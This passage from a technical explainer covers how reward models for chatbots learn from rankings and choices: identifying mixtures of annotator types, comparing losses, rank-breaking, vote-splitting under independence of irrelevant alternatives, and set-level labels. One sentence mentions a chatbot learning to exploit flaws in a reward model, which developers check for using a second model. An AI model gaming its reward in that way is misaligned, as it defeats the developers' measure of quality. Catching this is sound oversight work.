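A choice from three helps because it links two judgments by one person, since whoever picks the long answer prefers it to both of the others. Linking separate comparisons by the same person also works. Suppose tastes are split between β = 1 and β = −1, and each person compares two different pairs, each with a gap of one unit of detail. People make the same kind of choice both times (more detail or less) in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent if nobody cares about detail. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the problem with pairs as one that affects any finite amount of data per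 person, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. Under the theorem's other conditions, two comparisons per person are enough if the second answer depends only on the person's tastes. The overall votes give the averages of the odd powers of β, and the agreement between each person's two answers gives the averages of the even powers.

Learning one individual's β is harder than learning how tastes are distributed. It takes at least as many varied comparisons from that person as the reward has parameters, which is impractical for a large model.

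### Comparing pairs with choices from three

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. Chidambaram and colleagues extend it to several types of people with a method called EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of the chatbot, one per type, and repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given their answers.
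2. Retrain each copy on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and update the estimated share of each type.

If half the people have β = 2 and half have β = −2, someone who picks the long answer from the three above has a 98 percent chance of being in the first group, while someone who picks the medium answer is equally likely to be in either.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people who chose the phrase that best fitted their personality. Each of the 990 phrases scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Groups 1 and 2 had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30 percent of the population, while group 3 cared about other traits. Each person chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the best copy for each group predicted that group's preferences.

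| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups known in advance, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options gave better results for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts. In pairwise data, these groups' preferences cancel out, so the population looks as if 60 percent have no preference and 40 percent belong to group 3. It therefore makes sense that a single policy was at least as good for group 3.

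This evidence is fairly weak, though. If each figure comes from the 256 evaluation examples the paper lists, its standard error is about 3 points. A choice from three also carries more information than a choice from two, so asking for one might have helped even without cancellation. The features took only three values, so the theorem does not apply directly to this experiment.

In another experiment, 1,500 simulated people each gave 32 pairwise answers based on polls from four countries. EM-DPO could therefore link many answers from the same person, but its average accuracy was 73.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a single policy.

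### When three are too few

So far, each person's β has determined their reward for every response. Suppose instead that each type of person can have any reward for each response, with no features connecting the rewards. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer can't determine every mixture of k such types, so two types need rankings of at least four items and three types need at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that this limit remains when the items come from a larger pool, if each person still ranks only 2k − 1 of them.

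The proof uses one response, A, that the types value differently, and several others that are tied within each type. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's position. For rankings of three, there are only three positions, so the data consist of three shares that add up to 100 percent. Two very different populations can produce the same three shares, as in this example built from the formula in the proof:

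| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type | 70% of people; put A first 40% of the time | 80% of people; put A first 60% of the time |
| Smaller type | 30% of people; put A first 80% of the time | 20% of people; put A first 20% of the time |
| A's position among three (first, second, third) | 52%, 29%, 19% | 52%, 29%, 19% |
| A's position among four (first to fourth) | 43.4%, 25.9%, 18.1%, 12.6% | 42.9%, 27.4%, 16.6%, 13.1% |

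Only population 2 includes people who think A is worse than the others. If A is the answer with a safety warning, rankings of three could not show whether a fifth of users dislike warnings.

The last row adds a fourth response, tied with B and C. Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of four responses always determine a mixture of two types. The shares now differ between the two populations, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Even an engineer who knew that one of these two populations was the true one would need about 4,500 rankings of the same four responses to choose between them with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

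A published analysis of an Irish election divided voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Identifying four blocs requires at least eight candidates, so Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easier to check by hand, in which each annotator's ranking never changes. In one population, half the annotators rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Each annotator sees only three of the four responses.

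| Responses shown | Camps ABCD and BADC | Camps ABDC and BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD, BAD | ABD, BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD, ADC | ADC, ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD, BDC | BDC, BCD |

In every row, both populations give the same two rankings, each from half the annotators. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three contains both pairs. A ranking of all four responses would distinguish the populations. So would asking the same person to compare A with B and C with D, which takes less work than ranking three responses.

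### Why the theorems are consistent

Fox and colleagues show that choices among three responses are enough, while Zhao and colleagues show that rankings of three are not. The results are compatible because the two groups make different assumptions about how a person's rewards for different responses are related.

Take the two populations that rank A the same way among three responses. Suppose A has one safety warning, B and C have none, and each person's reward is proportional to the number of warnings. If an engineer replaces A with a version that has two warnings, every reward gap doubles. The new version comes first 62 percent of the time in population 1 and 68 percent in population 2, so the engineer can now tell the populations apart using rankings of three. But if rewards can take any value, the new version's reward is unknown for each type, so adding it gives the engineer more unknowns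 as well as more data.

A neural network reward model is somewhere between these cases. It uses the same parameters for all responses, but it learns its own features, and the reward need not be linear in any feature an engineer could name. Chidambaram and colleagues list identification with non-linear rewards as an open question.

Both negative results also show only that some mixtures cannot be determined. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2022) that, for two types with free rewards, pairs determine almost every mixture if there are at least five items, and choices from sets of three do so if there are at least four. "Almost every" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible mixtures, just as a line takes up no volume in a room.

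Counting unknowns helps explain why pairs need five items. With four items, there are seven unknowns (three reward gaps for each of the two types, plus the share of one type) but only six pairs. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

The MoPLEx example is consistent with this result because its annotators never make mistakes, whereas annotators in the Plackett–Luce model do. If the example's annotators followed that model, with a reward gap of 2 between neighbours in each camp's order, they would choose C from A, C and D 1.7 percent of the time in the first population and 6.0 percent in the second. A few hundred choices would be enough to detect the difference. But telling the populations apart this way depends on people's errors having exactly the assumed form, as does recovering the size of rewards from noisy comparisons.

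The result holds for almost every mixture, but one exception, two equal camps with opposite tastes, is quite plausible in a dispute about politics or tone. Mixtures close to an exception can be determined in principle, but this may take far more data than anyone will collect. Zhang and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the probabilities are known exactly.

### Experiments with longer rankings

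Li and colleagues ran a simulation with two, three and four types of people. Each response was a list of integers, one for each type, and each type ranked responses by its own integer. The researchers trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses and measured how often it matched a new ranking to the right type. With pairs, the model did little better than chance (33 percent for three types and 25 percent for four), even with 100,000 rankings. Pairs also failed to fully recover the groups when there were only two types. Longer rankings improved accuracy, and lengths above 2k recovered the true types.

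Some of this improvement would occur even without the identification problem, because a single comparison gives little information about who made it. If the integers are independent, someone who knew the four types perfectly could match only 47 percent of single comparisons to the right type, since several types often agree about a pair. With rankings of four responses, they could match 94 percent. But the model's accuracy on pairs was near 25 percent, well below 47, so it evidently failed to learn the types from them.

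Li and colleagues then tested their method, MoPLEx, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt. They treated rankings by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness as coming from four types of people. MoPLEx matched 70.9 percent of rankings to the right criterion, while methods based on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models matched about 27 percent.

Four types need rankings of at least eight responses, so the researchers added chatbot responses below the original ones in each ranking, without asking anyone to judge them. This raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 70.7 to 75.0 percent, with standard deviations of nearly 3 points across three runs.

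This step can't improve identification, because the extra responses don't depend on who the annotator is. Two populations that rank the original four responses identically will still look identical afterwards. Li and colleagues prove an identification result for the longer rankings, but it assumes data on every possible ranking, and their procedure never produces rankings with generated responses at the top. Any real gain more likely comes from the model learning something true about quality, since a ranking model trained on each criterion scored 81 percent of the generated responses below the originals.

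The other dataset contained pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, and MoPLEx matched 57.1 percent of the comparisons to the right profile. The choices alone could not produce this accuracy. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so if the profiles are equally common, the choice alone can identify the right profile at most 2 times in 12, or 17 percent of the time. The prompts or responses must also have differed between profiles, and MoPLEx was partly using those differences rather than people's preferences.

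### How long a ranking should be

An engineer who only needs to know whether a 50–50 vote hides two opposed camps can ask for a choice among three options, as long as the third falls between the other two on the disputed feature. A near-duplicate of one option is a poor third because it can make indifferent people look like two strongly opposed camps. If people don't care about length but treat two copies of the short answer as one option, the long answer gets half the votes. Plackett–Luce predicts nearly the same share, 49 percent, when tastes are split between β = 2 and β = −2.

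If there may be two types of people whose rewards follow no known features, four responses are the minimum for a guarantee. Not everyone has to rank all four. Zhao and Xia prove that either of two cheaper designs also determines the mixture:

- Some annotators name the best and second-best responses in order, and others compare pairs.
- Different annotators choose the best from sets of two, three and four.

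The design that uses only choices works because comparing choices from different sets shows how often one response comes second to another. Suppose 50 percent of people choose B when the options are B, C and D, but only 30 percent do when A is added. The 20 percent who switched from B to A must rank A first and B second. This calculation assumes that adding A doesn't change how people judge the other responses.

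For more than two types, it is unknown how long rankings must be to determine every mixture, but Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of eight responses determine almost every mixture of up to six types, and rankings of ten almost every mixture of up to 24. A ranking of eight implies 28 pairwise comparisons. The proofs assume that people order the worst responses by the same rule as the best, which will not hold for annotators who get tired halfway down the ranking.

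According to Zhao and Xia, an engineer can also divide this work by replacing full rankings of eight items with two kinds of shorter ones. Some annotators put their top four in order, and others rank sets of four. However, the theorem requires data on all 70 possible sets of four.

For most projects, it is probably better to keep rankings to three or four responses and have each annotator judge several sets. The dataset then needs an anonymous identifier for each annotator, because their answers can't be linked without one. Longer rankings are worth the effort mainly when an engineer can get only one answer from each person or plans to use a voting rule that needs complete rankings.

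Whatever the length of the ranking, engineers should fit the mixture several times from different starting points before acting on the types it finds. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM methods are sensitive to where they start. If two runs fit the data equally well but describe different groups of people, it isn't safe to use those groups to personalise the system. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all have missed another mixture that fits just as well.

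## Training a reward model on rankings and choices

A reward model can learn to score individual responses from annotators' judgments, whether they ranked several responses or picked the best one. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores match those judgments. Two models trained on the same judgments with different losses can give the highest reward to different responses.

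### Three losses for one ranking

Losses in learning-to-rank are pointwise, pairwise or listwise, depending on how many items each term involves. Suppose an annotator ranks three of the answers about bathroom mould in the order A, B, C, and a partly trained reward model scores them 2, 1 and −1.

A pointwise loss compares each score with a target for that response alone. With squared error, it is

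pointwise loss = sum over responses of (score − target)².

A ranking contains no target scores, so the engineer has to invent some. If the targets are 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the loss is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, even though the model's scores put the responses in the right order.

A pairwise loss uses only the differences between scores. For each pair, it takes the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's answer:

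pairwise loss = sum over pairs of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score),

where σ, as before, turns the difference into that probability. The pairs A–B, A–C and B–C contribute 0.31, 0.05 and 0.13, for a total of 0.49.

A listwise loss uses the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking:

listwise loss = −log [exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))] − log [exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))].

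The loss here is 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48. If the annotator had only picked A as the best, the loss would be just the first term, 0.35.

| Loss | Annotator ranks A, B, C | Annotator ranks B, A, C | A, B, C, with 10 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 3 | 281 |
| Pairwise | 0.49 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Listwise | 0.48 | 1.40 | 0.48 |

The last column shows that only the pointwise loss depends on the level of the scores. This is useful if the targets are real ratings, but if an engineer assigned them based on positions in a ranking, the level is arbitrary.

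### What recent reward models use

Engineers often train on pairs even when they have ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes a method for mathematical reasoning that estimates numerically how promising each step is, then turns these estimates into pairs of good and bad steps. Training on the pairs gave more accurate reasoning than fitting the numbers directly. Pairs also did better at ordering recordings by speech quality, but in older experiments on Atari games neither approach was consistently better.

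*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the losses more directly. It uses each loss to train the same model to judge reasoning steps, with identical correct and incorrect steps as data, and finds that the pairwise loss leads to fewer false positives. But a false-positive rate normally depends on a cut-off between good and bad steps, which a pairwise loss does not determine. Anyone who uses such a model to accept or reject steps has to set the cut-off with other data.

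The words "pointwise" and "pairwise" can describe the model instead of the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a model pointwise if it scores each response separately and pairwise if it reads two responses and picks one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a production chatbot, uses both kinds. Its "pointwise" model learns from pairs through the pairwise loss above, so its scores have no fixed level. The developers train the chatbot on this model's scores but evaluate it with both models, partly to catch cases where the chatbot has learned to exploit flaws in one of them.

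A few models take a whole list of responses as input. *RewardAnything* (2025) scores all n responses in one call, whereas scoring them separately takes n calls and comparing every pair takes on the order of n² calls. This saves computation, but a response's score can depend on the other responses in the list.

InstructGPT's developers collected rankings but trained the reward model on pairs instead of using a listwise loss. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses. The averaging also stopped prompts with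 long rankings from dominating the training.

### Which pairs to keep

Splitting a ranking into pairs is called rank-breaking. With unlimited data, some splits recover the Plackett–Luce rewards exactly, but others do not. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proves that, to recover the rewards from complete rankings, a split that compares the response in some position with any response below it must compare that response with every response below it.

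Plackett–Luce builds a ranking in rounds, with one of the remaining responses chosen in each. The winner of a round beats every other response in it. When either A or C wins a round that includes both, the odds that it is A are exp(r(A)) to exp(r(C)). Counting each winner against every response it beat therefore gives the right odds for every pair.

Keeping only adjacent pairs breaks the rule. The ranking A, B, C then yields A over B and B over C but not A over C, even though A ranked two places above C. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and −1, A beats C in 95 percent of all rankings but in only 90 percent of those where they are adjacent. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry fit would recover from each way of splitting rankings into pairs, given unlimited rankings of the three responses.

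| Pairs kept from each ranking | Reward gap, A to B | Reward gap, B to C |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 2 |
| First against each of the others | 1 | 2 |
| All pairs | 1 | 2 |
| Adjacent pairs only | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| First against last only | 1.92 | 2.26 |
| Each of the others against last | 1.62 | 2.07 |

The split that keeps only the first and last responses nearly doubles the gap between A and B, even though the difference between the responses it keeps is usually clear. A chatbot trained on the result would value A's safety warning at almost twice its true worth. No split in the table changes the order of the responses, so checking only the order would not reveal the problem.

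Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues had earlier shown in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that adjacent pairs recover the rewards only if all the rewards are equal. They also tested ways of splitting rankings into pairs on up to 1,000 simulated rankings of ten items. Using all pairs gave about the same squared error as fitting the Plackett–Luce likelihood, while using only adjacent pairs gave a larger error.

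On 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the estimates from adjacent pairs did not converge to the target, and those from all pairs were also less accurate than the likelihood method's. The researchers suggest that Plackett–Luce does not describe people's taste in sushi well. However, their target was the likelihood method's result on the full dataset, which gave that method an advantage.

Splitting each ranking into all its pairs is the safest choice when the Plackett–Luce model is in doubt. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the noise in people's judgments follows a normal distribution, this is the only split that works, and the pairwise formula must match that distribution instead of Bradley–Terry. Comparing only the top-ranked response with the others works under Plackett–Luce but fails when the noise is normal.

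### Ties and partial rankings

These rules are for complete rankings. An annotator may instead name the two best of four responses without ordering them, or give several responses the same number of stars. Training on all the pairs from such an answer can produce the wrong rewards even if Plackett–Luce is true. The last row of the table shows what happens when an engineer asks for the worst of three responses and counts the other two as winners.

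In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) explain which pairs can be used without biasing the rewards. A response can be compared with everything below it if its position is certain, meaning that every other response is known to be either above or below it. Suppose an annotator puts response 1 first, then responses 2, 3 and 4 in no particular order, then 5, then 6. The usable pairs are response 1 against each of the other five, and response 5 against response 6. The ranking also implies that response 2 is better than response 5, but including that pair would bias the rewards.

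Star ratings can leave no safe pairs. If A and B get five stars while C and D get three, no response's exact position is known. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing whole groups. The probability that A and B both come ahead of C and D is the probability of choosing A then B, plus the probability of choosing B then A. With the rewards used earlier (2 for A, 1 for B and D, and −1 for C), this is 0.26 + 0.15, or 41 percent.

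The calculation is slow for large groups, because a top group of ten has 3.6 million possible orders. Khetan and Oh therefore let the engineer limit the size of the groups, which makes the calculation faster but less accurate.

The analysis of safe pairs requires the form of the answer to be fixed in advance, as when every annotator names their two best responses. With star ratings, the annotator decides how many responses tie, and the ties may depend on how good the responses are. Engineers who convert ratings into pairs should therefore check the fitted reward gaps against some directly collected comparisons.

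### What splitting costs in precision

Correctly splitting rankings into pairs recovers the true rewards with enough data, but it may need more data than a listwise loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model, fitting whole rankings and fitting all their pairs both lead to the true reward, and that fitting whole rankings is more precise with plenty of data.

Their formula for the variance has a simple solution when all the responses have equal rewards. The table shows, based on this solution, how many independent comparisons, each of a randomly chosen pair and from a different person, would give the same precision as one ranking.

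| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Listwise loss | All pairs | First against the others | Pairs that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 4 |

Compared with using a listwise loss, splitting rankings of three into all pairs raises the variance by only about 4 percent, while splitting rankings of nine raises it by 14 percent. An engineer who splits rankings of nine into pairs would need 1,140 of them to match the precision that a listwise loss gets from 1,000. This modest increase comes from giving too much weight to the top of the ranking, since the first response wins eight pairs and the eighth wins only one.

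Weighting the pairs differently can recover most of this precision. Khetan and Oh show that the weights can vary between positions as long as all pairs won by the same response have equal weight. When rewards are equal, dividing each pair's weight by the number of responses left in that round gives the same precision as the listwise loss.

A ranking of nine provides much less information than 36 separate comparisons because its pairs come from one person and overlap. An engineer who treats them as independent will report standard errors 55 percent as large as they should be. The table also suggests that a ranking of nine should get about three times the weight of a ranking of four. InstructGPT's developers used averaging, which gave the two rankings equal weight. Without it, the ranking of nine would have had six times the weight. Equal weighting may still have been the right choice for a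 neural network that was overfitting to individual prompts.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study pairs that don't overlap. The engineer pairs up the responses at random and uses the ranking only to see which response in each pair won. The outcomes are independent under Plackett–Luce, so ordinary standard errors are correct. If people rank randomly chosen items, using either these pairs or all pairs gives an error within a factor of the best any method could achieve, and that factor grows slowly with the number of items. But that result ignores constant factors, and for rankings of nine the table implies that non-overlapping pairs need about three times as many rankings as a listwise loss.

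These figures also assume that people rank nine responses as carefully as two. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at a time.

### When similar responses split the vote

The losses compare differently if people's choices don't follow Plackett–Luce. That model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so adding a third response cannot change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences between texts violate this assumption because many texts are nearly equivalent.

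They give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. When "feline" becomes a third option, the cat lovers split between two words for the same animal, and "dog" should still get half. But a Plackett–Luce model that assigns all three answers equal rewards predicts that each gets a third.

Training a reward model on choices among several responses can give the less popular kind of response a higher reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer detailed answers, 40 percent prefer short ones, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. Each person chooses from two detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers get 30 percent of the votes each, and the short one gets 40 percent. The Plackett–Luce model can match these shares exactly, but only by making the short answer's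 reward higher than each detailed answer's by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If people instead compare one detailed answer with one short one, the detailed answer gets 60 percent of the votes, and its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but it makes no difference in this example. For every 100 people, the detailed answers win 30 + 30 = 60 comparisons with the short answer, and the short answer wins 2 × 40 = 80. Odds of 80 to 60 again give the short answer an advantage of log(4/3).

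Complete rankings help because they also record what people would choose if their favourite were missing. For example, given two detailed answers and a short one, someone who ranks one detailed answer first will rank the other second.

| Data from the same people | Loss | Kind with the higher reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed answer against one short | Pairwise | Detailed | 0.41 |
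| Best of two detailed and one short | Listwise | Short | 0.29 |
| Best of two detailed and one short | Pairwise, winner against each loser | Short | 0.29 |
| Complete ranking of the three | Pairwise, all pairs | Detailed | 0.41 |
| Complete ranking of the three | Listwise | Detailed | 0.69 |

The listwise loss now has the opposite bias and favours the kind of answer with more copies. It would give the detailed answers a higher reward even if only 45 percent of people preferred them. Splitting complete rankings into all pairs gives the same result as asking about pairs directly, as long as seeing the third answer doesn't change how people compare the other two. This is a good reason to use all pairs despite the small loss of precision. Choices from three can reveal mixed preference types that pairs hide, but they are a poor basis for fitting one reward.

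### How common the reversal might be

In real data, the number of responses of each kind varies from one set to the next. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited choices from sets of three or more, the more popular kind gets the lower reward if its share of votes is smaller than its average share of the places in sets that contain both kinds. If a chatbot drafts N responses for each set and writes the popular kind with probability q, that average share is

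(q − q^N) / (1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N).

In a pair with one response of each kind, the kind that most people prefer gets the higher reward. Larger sets can require more than a simple majority. If a chatbot already writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time, that kind gets the higher reward only if more than 66 percent of people prefer it for sets of four, or more than 78 percent for sets of ten. A kind that 60 percent of people prefer would therefore get the lower reward in both cases. This becomes more likely as the chatbot improves, because it writes more responses of the popular kind and they split the votes.

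The proof assumes that people are indifferent between responses of the same kind and that the reward model scores those responses equally. It applies to both ordinary RLHF and DPO. In simulations, the popular kind had 60 percent support and the chatbot initially wrote it 80 percent of the time. With both methods, the chatbot learned to produce the popular kind when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on larger sets.

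Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied mostly concise answers and GPT-4 mostly informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, with instructions to prefer concise answers 30 percent of the time and informative ones 70 percent. There were two training sets of 800 queries each:

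- In one, each query had two responses, one from each model.
- In the other, each query had four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time in both cases. The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the preferred response about 70 percent of the time, while the model trained on sets of four did so less than 50 percent of the time. Random noise would give about 50 percent, so the second model had learned to favour the GPT-3.5 responses. This is the expected result of vote-splitting, because 70 percent of the votes divided among three GPT-4 responses is about 23 percent each, less than the 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 response.

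The experiment shows that a neural network does not automatically avoid the problem, even though it has access to the text of the responses and could potentially have used that to detect that three of them were alike. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, because the main results are for one prompt, although the researchers report similar results for others, and every set of four had the same lopsided mix of responses. Real annotators might also care about differences between the three GPT-4 responses, which would make those responses less like copies.

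Training on pairs can still fail when a method trains the chatbot directly and treats the logarithm of the probability it gives each response as the reward. Suppose people prefer one idea to another by 60 to 40, and there are 10 ways to write the popular idea and 100 ways to write the other. To match the votes, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The chatbot then expresses the popular idea only 15 / (15 + 100) = 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that two such methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail in this way. They expect this to bias the chatbot toward long answers, because a longer message can usually be worded in more ways.

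### How to detect vote-splitting

Testing on more data of the same kind can miss the problem. In the example with two detailed answers and one short one, the Plackett–Luce model predicts the votes of 30, 30 and 40 percent perfectly. No model could predict new choices from that set more accurately, so the error appears only when the set changes.

The most direct check is to show the same responses in sets of different sizes:

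1. Choose two responses of different kinds, such as one detailed answer and one short one.
2. Ask one group of people to choose between them, and another group to choose from those two and a reworded copy of the detailed answer. Assign people to the groups at random.
3. Calculate the odds between the original two responses in each group. Under IIA, they should be equal.

In the example, the odds of the detailed answer against the short one are 60 to 40 in the first group and 30 to 40 in the second. About 160 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeating the check on several prompts is best, since only some responses have close substitutes.

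Most datasets contain each response only once or twice, which rules out this comparison. An engineer can instead train one reward model on pairs and another on larger sets, using the same pool of responses and annotators, then test both on new pairs. If the two models score different kinds of response higher, the format of the question is affecting the reward.

An engineer can also test IIA on existing data by sorting the sets by their mix of responses and refitting the reward model on each group. With the 60–40 population, the fitted reward for a detailed answer would be 1.50 higher than for a short one in sets with one detailed answer and three short ones, but 0.69 lower in sets with three detailed answers and one short one. Under IIA, the two gaps would be the same apart from random error. To sort the sets, the engineer needs some label for the kinds of response, such as length or which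 model wrote them. The dataset also has to record every response the annotator saw, not just the chosen response and one rejected one.

A failed check shows that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is false, but not why. Near-duplicate responses are one cause, but people with different tastes can produce the same pattern even without them. Annotators may also have skimmed a long list and never considered some options. Asking some annotators to explain their choices, or varying the order of the list, helps to separate these causes.

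### Models that drop the assumption

If the checks fail and collecting pairs or complete rankings isn't practical, the engineer needs a different model of choice. One option is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, where IIA holds within each type of person but not for the population. If one type strongly prefers detailed answers and another strongly prefers short ones, a mixture can predict both 60 and 40 percent for pairs and 30, 30 and 40 percent for the set of three.

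Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that a mixture with enough types can approximate any choice model as closely as desired. But this flexibility makes the types harder to determine. Zhao and colleagues showed how many responses people must rank for the data to determine a single mixture.

To account for similar responses, the model has to let their noise rise and fall together. Plackett–Luce is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and picking the highest total. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal average rewards, each gets a third of the votes by symmetry. Drawing the independent noise from the same normal distribution instead leaves these shares unchanged, although independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) no longer holds exactly. If "cat" and "feline" always have the same noise, they act as one option, and "dog"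 gets half the votes. The engineer then needs some way to tell which responses are similar.

In a "consider then choose" model, an annotator first narrows a long list to a few options and then picks from those. A good response can therefore lose because the annotator never considered it. Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024) point out that choices do not uniquely determine how likely each option is to be considered, even in simple models and even if the options' rewards are already known. They extend the model to rankings of people's top few options. When training a reward model, it is simpler to keep lists short and shuffle them, so that annotators are more likely to read everything.

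A reward model that takes the whole list as input, as in *RewardAnything*, could also learn that two of the responses are copies. Its scores may then change with the list, so the developer has to decide which list to use when training the chatbot. Mixtures require a similar decision because they produce one reward for each type of person. The developer can get a single score by using the model to predict how often a response would beat a fixed reference response in a pair. In the 60–40 example, with a short answer as the reference, each detailed answer scores 60 percent and another short answer scores 50 percent, however many copies of each there are.

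## Labelling a whole set because of something in it

People often judge a whole set by a single item in it. A moderator reports a conversation because of one reply, and a teacher rejects a proof because of one wrong step. Multiple-instance learning uses such labels to learn about the individual items. As Sabato and Tishby (2011) recount in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, the field began in 1997 with a problem in drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to its target if at least one shape fits. Chemists can measure whether the molecule binds, but not which shape fits.

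The standard assumption is that annotators follow the any-item rule, flagging a set if at least one item in it is faulty. *SafeMIL* (2025), which learns safe behaviour from recorded trajectories that people did not prefer, writes 1 for a faulty item and 0 for an acceptable one, so the set's label is the largest label among its items. The four answers about bathroom mould get a flag because C recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. Unlike a comparison, the flag shows that something in the set fails an absolute standard.

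### Other rules for labelling a set

The same four answers get different labels under different rules. In the table, only C is faulty, and the rewards are the same as in earlier examples (2 for A, 1 for B and D, and −1 for C).

| Rule | Label for the four answers | What a label can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Any item is faulty | Flagged | No flag clears every item |
| All items are faulty | Not flagged | A flag condemns every item |
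| At least two are faulty | Not flagged | No flag means one fault at most |
| Majority | Acceptable | Which kind is more common |
| Proportion | 25% faulty | How many are faulty, but not which |
| Sum of rewards | 3 | The total, but not how it divides |

*Learning from Majority Label* (2025) adds a graded version of the any-item rule for judging severity, in which the whole set gets the label of its worst item. Annotators need to know which rule to apply. If some of them flag a set only for repeated lapses, an engineer who assumes the any-item rule will accept faulty items from the sets they left unflagged.

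Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, give a simple test for whether a rule lets an engineer learn item labels from sets of independently drawn items. The test compares a set in which every item is acceptable with one in which every item is faulty. If the rule gives both sets the same label, a model can predict every set label correctly and still be wrong about every item. The rules in the table pass, as long as sets are large enough for the rule to apply. "Exactly one of these two is unsafe" fails because it is false for both a pair of safe responses and a pair of unsafe ones.

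Proportions are more informative than flags because changing any one item's label changes the proportion. Suppose every item is faulty and a model misses 10 percent of them. With sets of four, the model predicts the wrong flag only if it misses all four items, which happens in 0.01 percent of sets, but it predicts the wrong proportion in 34 percent. This is an extreme case, and flags hide fewer mistakes when faults are rare.

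However, an annotator can stop reading at the first fault when flagging a set, but has to judge every item to give a proportion. At that point it makes more sense to record which items were faulty. Learning from proportions is most useful when the proportions already exist, such as complaint rates from a service that keeps individual complaints private.

### Which items a flag implicates

Suppose annotators flag the sets {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, but not {A, B}. Since {A, B} wasn't flagged, neither A nor B is faulty, so C, D or both must be. More labels on these sets can't show which, because C and D always appear together. If annotators then don't flag a set that contains D but not C, D isn't faulty, so C must be.

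If the labels contain no mistakes, every item in an unflagged set is acceptable. An item is certainly faulty only if it appears in a flagged set whose other items have all been cleared. Any remaining item could be either. In an extreme case that Sabato and Tishby describe, every set contains one faulty item and one acceptable item. Annotators then flag every set, so their labels give no information about which items are faulty.

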